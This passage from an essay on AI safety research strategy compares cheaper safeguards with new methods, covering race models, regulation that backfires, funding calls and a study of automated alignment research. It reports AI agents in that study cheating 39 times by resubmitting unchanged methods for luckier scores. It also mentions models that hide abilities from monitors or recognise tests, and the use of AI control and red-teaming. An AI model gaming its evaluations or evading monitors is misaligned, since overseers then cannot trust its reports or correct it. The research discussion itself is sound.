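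The main result is that, when developers are identical, a higher computing price makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose every developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. Safety then changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, that factor is 0.84, because the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety work increases it. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19 and safety improves. Cheaper computing leads developers to buy more for both purposes, so it reduces safety in the first case and increases it in the second. Jensen and colleagues checked the main result numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove it.

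The model has a single price that covers both performance and safety, so it doesn't show what happens when only a safety method gets cheaper. The paper never varies that single price by itself, but its equations allow this.

In one example, two identical developers have α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, lose only the prize if a disaster happens, and each start with a 90% chance of not causing one. Cutting the price of all computing by 63% lowers that chance to about 89%, while making the same cut only for computing used for safety raises it to about 92%. With the safety-only cut, each developer also uses about 16% more computing for performance, but this offsets only part of the safety gain.

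This is a single example, and its fixed prize limits what a developer can gain from extra performance. The offset could be larger if a system's value rose without limit as it became more capable, as in the *Notes*. Still, the example shows that cheaper computing and cheaper safety can have opposite effects in the same race.

Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising computing for only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about rivals and can be careful. A smaller subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety, because it puts pressure on the others to take less care.

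### Cautious companies and reckless ones

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, argues that safety research can help reckless companies win. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
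2. Cautious companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the new safeguards that researchers propose.

When researchers show that another safeguard is necessary, cautious companies install it and slow down, while reckless ones carry on without it. Investors then favour the faster companies, whose better models also help them build the next ones. As a result, the leading company is more reckless than the leader would have been without the research. On this view, strong research backed by enforced rules would be best, but even weak research would be safer than strong research without such rules.

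The argument depends on safeguards being costly. If they make each generation of models take 20% longer to build, a cautious company finishes its fifth generation when a reckless one finishes its sixth. If they add only 1%, the cautious company takes 100 generations to fall one behind. Cheaper safeguards also weaken the fourth premise, because a reckless company saves less by refusing them. The author calls the second premise perhaps the weakest, and accepts that research could undermine it by reducing the computing needed for safety testing.

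When research identifies a new safeguard, cautious companies feel obliged to spend more, whereas research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper reduces what they feel obliged to spend. The post's argument therefore gives some reason to favour research that makes existing safeguards cheaper when no law is expected.

Cautious companies lose time when a model fails a test, and they may turn down profitable contracts, however cheap the safety methods are. The post cites a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk and barred federal contractors from using its products. The author also warns that investors might avoid cautious companies even if safety testing became cheap.

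So far there is little sign that caution has made a company lose its lead. The post says that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. According to Axios, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with its strict filters, it claimed that the model beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's on every benchmark. The long training pauses later in 2026 may be a harder test of whether a cautious company can keep up.

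### A weak rule on the wrong company

If cheap methods do lead to a law, the law can backfire by applying to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to share revenue, and then the developer builds its system. Finally, the specialist can make the system safer before selling it. In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Either company can withdraw, which leaves both with nothing.

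The table works through the paper's numerical examples for companies that share revenue equally. Safety and profit are in arbitrary units.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
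| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies would have reached 0.5 without a rule, setting a minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe. The developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 without any help, so it stops spending on safety and keeps more of its revenue. The specialist then does all the safety work for almost no profit.

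With a legal minimum for both companies, safety doubles and each earns a third more. They couldn't rely on a private promise instead, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at a final level of 0.75. A developer that expected this would not add 0.5. The law makes each company's promise credible, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

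Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will backfire. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached without a law can't backfire. In simulations of a fuller version that adds performance, Laufer and colleagues find both the harmful effect and the beneficial one.

The warning doesn't directly apply to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they put duties on the developers of the most capable models. It would apply to a law that required a cheap filter only from businesses that build products on someone else's model, if the developer then dropped its own filter. Those businesses usually can't run activation probes, so they would have to replace the developer's cheap protection with something more expensive.

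The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, which fits weapons filters poorly. A developer that earns nothing extra from a filter has no investment of that kind to withdraw, unless it installed the filter for other reasons.

The equations also imply that a legal minimum that once improved safety can reduce it as methods get cheaper, if nobody raises the minimum. Suppose a law sets a minimum of 0.8 for the specialist alone. At the original costs, it raises final safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Research then halves both companies' costs. They would now reach 1.0 without the law, but under the law the developer earns more by contributing nothing and leaving the specialist to meet the minimum, so final safety stays at 0.8.

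### Laws that outlive their methods

A law that names a particular method can become outdated even faster. If a legislature had required chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025, when it looked promising, developers might now be paying for a check that no longer gives adequate protection by itself. They might also defend the old rule because they had already built the system it requires, as might any firm that sells the tool.

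A weak national law can cause a different kind of lock-in if it stops states from going further. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. She had not yet released the full text.

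In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft Great American AI Act's three-year freeze on state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, objected to a three-year limit because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A federal standard that suited the technology when it passed could be badly out of date before the states could act.

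A weak method can also make people think they are safer than they are. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that safety work makes companies more likely to deploy AI, and that if safety is very hard, systems they believe to be safe will often be unsafe. Suppose a filter cuts the risk of harm per system from 2% to 1%, but the developer thinks the new risk is 0.2% and deploys five times as many systems. The developer expects total harm to halve, but it rises to two and a half times its previous level.

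Official approval of a misleading safety benchmark could lead customers and lawmakers to mistake more capable models for safer ones. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines benchmarks that are meant to measure safety but largely track general capability. Scores on such a benchmark rise as models become more capable, even if developers do nothing for safety, and the overall risk need not fall. If a legislature made a good score the legal standard, developers would soon meet it at no extra cost. The paper recommends that developers claim better safety only when they have improved it by more than the general advance in capability would explain.

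### Weak laws as a first step

Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk would still accept a weak law. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is puzzled that writers who favour targeted regulation of catastrophic risks so often oppose the bills legislators actually propose. He is generally sceptical of AI regulation but supports rules aimed at such risks.

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), Michael Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but he welcomes weaker laws in the meantime. They can give regulators information and staff they would need under a stronger law. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections can also expose an alarming incident that persuades politicians to act. He sees little harm in publicly supporting a modest bill when no stronger one is competing with it, though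 campaigners who spend time on weak laws have less left for strong ones.

A weak law may reduce support for a stronger one. Suppose a weak law would do 1 unit of good, and a strong law would do 10 and has a 30% chance of passing if lawmakers wait. Waiting is worth 3 units on average. If passing the weak law first lowers the chance of the strong one to 25%, the average is 3.25 and the weak law is worth having. If the chance falls to 20%, the average is 2.8 and waiting would have been better. Nobody can estimate these chances very precisely, and research on whether small concessions lead to larger ones is mixed.

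Recent experience is mixed. Illinois built on California's law and added the audits that California had dropped, but in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

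The weak measures of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have satisfied voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll, taken about five weeks after the White House's voluntary accord with six technology companies, in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons, so it is only rough evidence of demand for safety laws.

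Careful drafting can reduce the risk that a law locks in a particular method. A legislature could require a result, such as blocking 95% of attacks in a test that an independent body renews every year, and let developers choose the cheapest method that achieves it. The test would have to stay secret enough that developers couldn't train specifically to pass it. Complying with such a standard can suddenly become expensive when a new model defeats the existing methods, but developers don't have to keep paying for a method that has failed.

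Some duties are hard to define by the outcome they require. For these, the statute could impose a general duty to control a risk, while a regulator keeps a separate list of methods that satisfy it. Each entry could expire after a year unless the regulator tested the method on current models and renewed it. An expiry date is safer than an instruction to review the list, because if an overworked regulator did nothing, approval of an old method would lapse instead of continuing. The general duty would still apply, and developers would have to show that whatever they used next worked.

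## How should a researcher or funder choose between cheaper methods and new ones?

A project that makes a safety method cheaper helps only if several things go right one after another. A rough estimate of its value multiplies them together:

expected value = chance that the research succeeds × chance that success changes adoption or law × chance that the method carries over × risk removed × share of the result that would not have happened anyway

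A cost-cutting project succeeds if it achieves the saving, and a project to invent a method succeeds if it produces one that works. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps going well. If two projects need different amounts of money, the funder should divide each result by the project's cost.

### Two invented projects

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. One would halve the cost of a monitor for AI agents, and the other would pursue a speculative new alignment method. The numbers below are illustrative, and a unit of risk means a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of an AI catastrophe.

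| Factor | Halving the cost of a monitor | Speculative new method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research succeeds | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that success changes adoption or law | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that the method carries over | 50% | 80% |
| Risk removed | 10 units | 30 units |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 30% | 60% |
| Expected value | 0.30 units | 0.36 units |

The new method comes out slightly ahead, even though it will probably fail. But the monitor's value is 0.6 times its chance of carrying over, so the monitor is the better choice if that chance is above 60%. It is worth 0.48 units at 80% but only 0.24 at 40%, where the funder should clearly prefer the new method.

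The new method may not carry over to future models either, since its inventors can test it only on models that exist. With the other numbers fixed, the monitor is the better choice whenever its chance of carrying over is more than three-quarters of the new method's. Someone who thinks the two chances are equal should therefore choose the monitor.

The least certain number is the new method's 5% chance of working. If the chance is 2%, the method's value falls to about 0.14 units, and the monitor is the better choice if its chance of carrying over is above 24%. If the chance is 10%, the new method is worth 0.72 units, which is more than the monitor is worth even if it is certain to carry over. Hardly anyone can tell in advance whether a research project has a 2% or a 10% chance of working, so the formula can't settle the general dispute between cheaper methods and new ones. It is more useful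 for comparing similar projects and for finding out which assumption is behind a disagreement.

It also leaves out the partial value of a method that works for two years and then fails, and the possibility that a saving has negative value because it leads developers to take more risk. A funder also shouldn't put everything into the project with the higher number, because a tenth team working on the same monitor adds much less than the first.

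### Would the developer have done it anyway?

The 30% in the monitor's column could come from an estimate of delay. If the developer would have made the same saving 12 months later, and the monitor stays useful for 40 months, the project accounts for 12/40 of the benefit.

Developers have good reason to make such savings themselves. If a company spends $1 billion a year running agents and a monitor adds 20%, monitoring costs it $200 million a year. Halving that would save $100 million a year, enough to employ 100 engineers at $1 million each. If the company would have found the saving itself only two months later, the outsider's share falls to 5%. The monitor project is then worth at most 0.1 units, which is less than the new method is worth, even if the project were certain to carry over.

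Companies have less incentive to make a method cheaper if nobody uses it yet. Cutting the cost of a monitor saves a company nothing unless the company already uses the monitor or wants to start. Outsiders probably add the most by working on methods that look protective but are so expensive that no developer has adopted them.

Developers also have better materials. *Constitutional Classifiers++* was written entirely by people at Anthropic and relied on the company's live traffic, its models' internal activations and an unreleased small model for the cascade's first stage. At Google, Kramár and colleagues worked with a separate team of at least 15 people that put probes into the live version of Gemini. They also had a version of Gemini trained only to be helpful, which outsiders can't normally get.

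### What outsiders can add

Outsiders can still publish techniques that companies take up. McKenzie and colleagues came from LASR Labs, several universities and two companies, none of them a frontier developer, and they didn't need any company's private traffic. They had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write prompts for each, then removed prompts that were ambiguous or in which a word such as "trivial" gave the answer away. For testing, they relabelled existing collections of conversations. They also released their code and training data.

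Google's researchers then used an idea from that work, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites it. The citation is weaker evidence of influence because it appears in a list of probe research going back to 2016. Anthropic might well have built the same filter without that work. A funder who wants to estimate the last factor would learn more from asking developers which outside papers changed something they deployed than from counting citations.

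Open-weight models are probably a better opportunity. Thousands of businesses may run the same model, and its developer may have little interest in safeguards. One outside group could train a probe for that model and share it with all of them. The probe wouldn't stop an attacker who runs the model privately, but it would help businesses that want protection and can't build it themselves.

There are few independent measurements of how much computation, delay and refusals safety methods add, and the developers' own figures come from different models and different traffic. An outside laboratory could run several published methods on one open-weight model and report all three figures for each. Lawmakers could then cite figures that didn't come from a company with an interest in the result.

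A laboratory without access to live traffic would have to use public conversations, which are an imperfect substitute. Anthropic set two of its filter designs to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. On live traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The public data therefore gave the rough size of the refusal rates but did not show that one design would refuse about twice as often as the other.

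Evaluation tools need less cooperation from developers. Anyone can use an open-source tool such as Petri, which simulates long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. An outsider's test also has the advantage of not being written by the company being graded. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that outside groups have their own advantages and can do as much good as a frontier developer.

### Where the money goes

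The largest recent funding calls are mostly for research on things other than lowering costs. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, none of them defined by making a method cheaper. The closest is activation monitoring, which covers how useful probes are, but Open Philanthropy did not mark it as one of its eight favourite topics.

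Open Philanthropy's reason is the critics' argument about carry-over. It expects many current techniques to break down once AI systems can outsmart the people overseeing them, and it doubts that ordinary engineering will fix this. It still set a high bar for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", and several of its favourite topics were stress tests of existing methods.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 agenda of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, calls current alignment techniques insufficient and asks for ones that keep working in unfamiliar situations. It also mentions expense as a difficulty in evaluating models. The call for proposals offered grants of up to $5 million and closed in May. Applicants could propose work outside the listed questions, so a good project on cheap evaluation might have qualified.

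The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of governments, charities and companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £27 million for projects chosen from more than 800 applications, an average of £450,000 each. It gives the same reason as the other funders, that methods that work today "may not hold up tomorrow". The three projects it describes are a new kind of AI system that limits its own agency, an economic theory of incentives for AI, and a more predictable training procedure.

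The Alignment Project aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and to design systems that don't attempt them, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. A cheaper monitor could serve the first aim, but an applicant would have to argue for it on those grounds. The programme also offers introductions to private funders, who may invest in commercial alignment products. Such investment might suit a cheap safety tool better than a research grant, because customers will pay for the tool if it saves them money. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

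No funder publishes how much it spends on cutting the cost of safety methods, and the amount can't be worked out from the funding calls. Funding for outside safety research is small in any case. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. That is less than an eighth of what the hypothetical company above would save each year by halving its monitoring bill.

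Companies already pay for much of the work on cost reduction, so it isn't necessarily neglected just because charities seldom ask for it. A charity that funded the same work would mostly save those companies money. The neglected areas seem to be those that no company profits from directly, such as independent measurement and safeguards for other people's open-weight models.

### AI systems that do the research

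Automation could change the estimate more than any funding call could. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The ten included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and leaking private information.

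For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, received a score and shared it with the other agents. Agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

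Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, they measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method's overall score was zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

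The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure in Petri's simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, so running all five for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the processors they train on or the people who built the system.

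Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal but never saw it run and couldn't improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and selecting the best favours lucky attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by random noise, the expected top score would still be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might also have produced stronger ideas.

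In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive but narrow, because Sonnet was optimising for the audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that companies now use.

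The monitor caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

These results are a reason to hesitate before spending years on cheaper methods. The agents were good at refining published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published approach. Starting them from a human researcher's idea made no difference on average. Cutting costs looks like a similar task, since an agent can try thousands of designs and keep the cheapest one that still blocks enough attacks. Google has already automated part of its search for probes. A developer with such agents might achieve in weeks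 a saving that an outside engineer had planned to work on for a year.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) provides similar evidence from another automated system, an open-source agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. This work also came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

But the agents needed people to tell them what counted as success. Chen and colleagues found that optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised, so people had to build and check several benchmarks for each failure. Agents have nothing to optimise for a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so 30-minute experiments would miss them. The study measured safety scores but not running costs, and it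 didn't include human attackers who adapt to each new filter.

Automation may also help outsiders. Anthropic released the agents' software, so a small charity could use it on open-weight models for a few thousand dollars. Researchers can also push agents towards new ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the result did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy in Petri's audits.

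Automation probably lowers the value of human work on routine cost-cutting more than that of human work on building tests, checking results and getting methods into use. It doesn't clearly favour human work on new methods, since agents may soon do much of that too. However, people will find it harder to tell whether a new theory of alignment is right than whether a probe uses less computation.

### Choosing a project

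A cost-cutting project should start with a method that someone isn't using because of its cost. The best evidence is that a developer has built the method but left it switched off, or that a regulator has rejected a rule as too expensive. Monitoring of AI agents is a better candidate than Anthropic's weapons filter, which is already cheap.

Outsiders should also be able to verify the result, because a saving that only the developer can confirm may come from quietly weakening the protection. A Redwood Research piece recommends methods that still work when the company installing them isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. This is one reason its author has favoured AI control, which aims to stop a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. An outside team can play the part of a misaligned model and see whether the safeguards stop it. Checking from outside whether a company has given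 a model good values is much harder.

The recipe should still work on new models. To test this, a funder could keep back a fifth of the grant until a new generation of models appears, then pay the team to repeat the work on one of them. If the team needs only a week, the recipe probably still works. If it has to start again, the funder has learned this at fairly little expense. Testing on a larger model from the same period, as Chen and colleagues did, is useful but less demanding, because a new generation may reason differently or recognise the test.

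Finally, the project should produce something that a regulator can write into a rule. For example, a regulator can check whether a developer's monitoring catches 90% of the sabotage attempts that an independent tester plants, with a fresh set each year, but has little to enforce if the rule only says "use good monitoring". The project could supply both the test and a cheap way to pass it. This criterion matters less if the aim is only voluntary adoption.

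Cheaper evaluation tools do fairly well on all four criteria. Testing takes months of skilled work, outsiders can repeat it, much of the software works with any model, and several laws already refer to evaluations. The tools are less reliable on models that recognise tests. Cheaper monitoring of agents' actions does well on cost and verification, but it is much more doubtful that it will carry over. A researcher who finds two projects roughly equal should probably choose the one that suits them better.

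### When each side would choose new methods

Defenders of the proposal have no reason to make a method cheaper if it doesn't work. If no known technique addresses a danger, such as a model that hides its abilities from every available monitor, they should want someone to invent one. They also have no reason to keep cutting a method's cost once it is so low that no company could credibly complain about it. Karnofsky's own list of 39 promising projects, compiled by 80,000 Hours, includes both building better classifiers against jailbreaks and deliberately training deceptive models to learn how to detect them.

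Critics who doubt that today's methods will carry over to far more capable systems would choose new ones much earlier. They would do so whenever an existing method depends on people being able to outsmart the model. They would accept a low chance of success in exchange for a method that might still work on those systems.

The choice depends on how much time is left before dangerous systems arrive. Open Philanthropy concedes that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques. If dangerous systems arrive in two years, a new theory that needs ten will come too late, and a cheap monitor that works for 18 months could be the better choice despite its limits. If they arrive in fifteen years, the theory will have time to mature, and today's monitor will probably be obsolete. Automated research could speed up work on the theory, but it could also bring dangerous systems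 sooner.

Critics who think cost isn't what blocks regulation don't have to recommend new methods instead. A company that refuses a cheap safeguard because nobody makes it accept one may refuse a new one for the same reason. A funder who, like the Redwood Research author, prefers to press companies harder might do better to fund advocacy than either kind of research.
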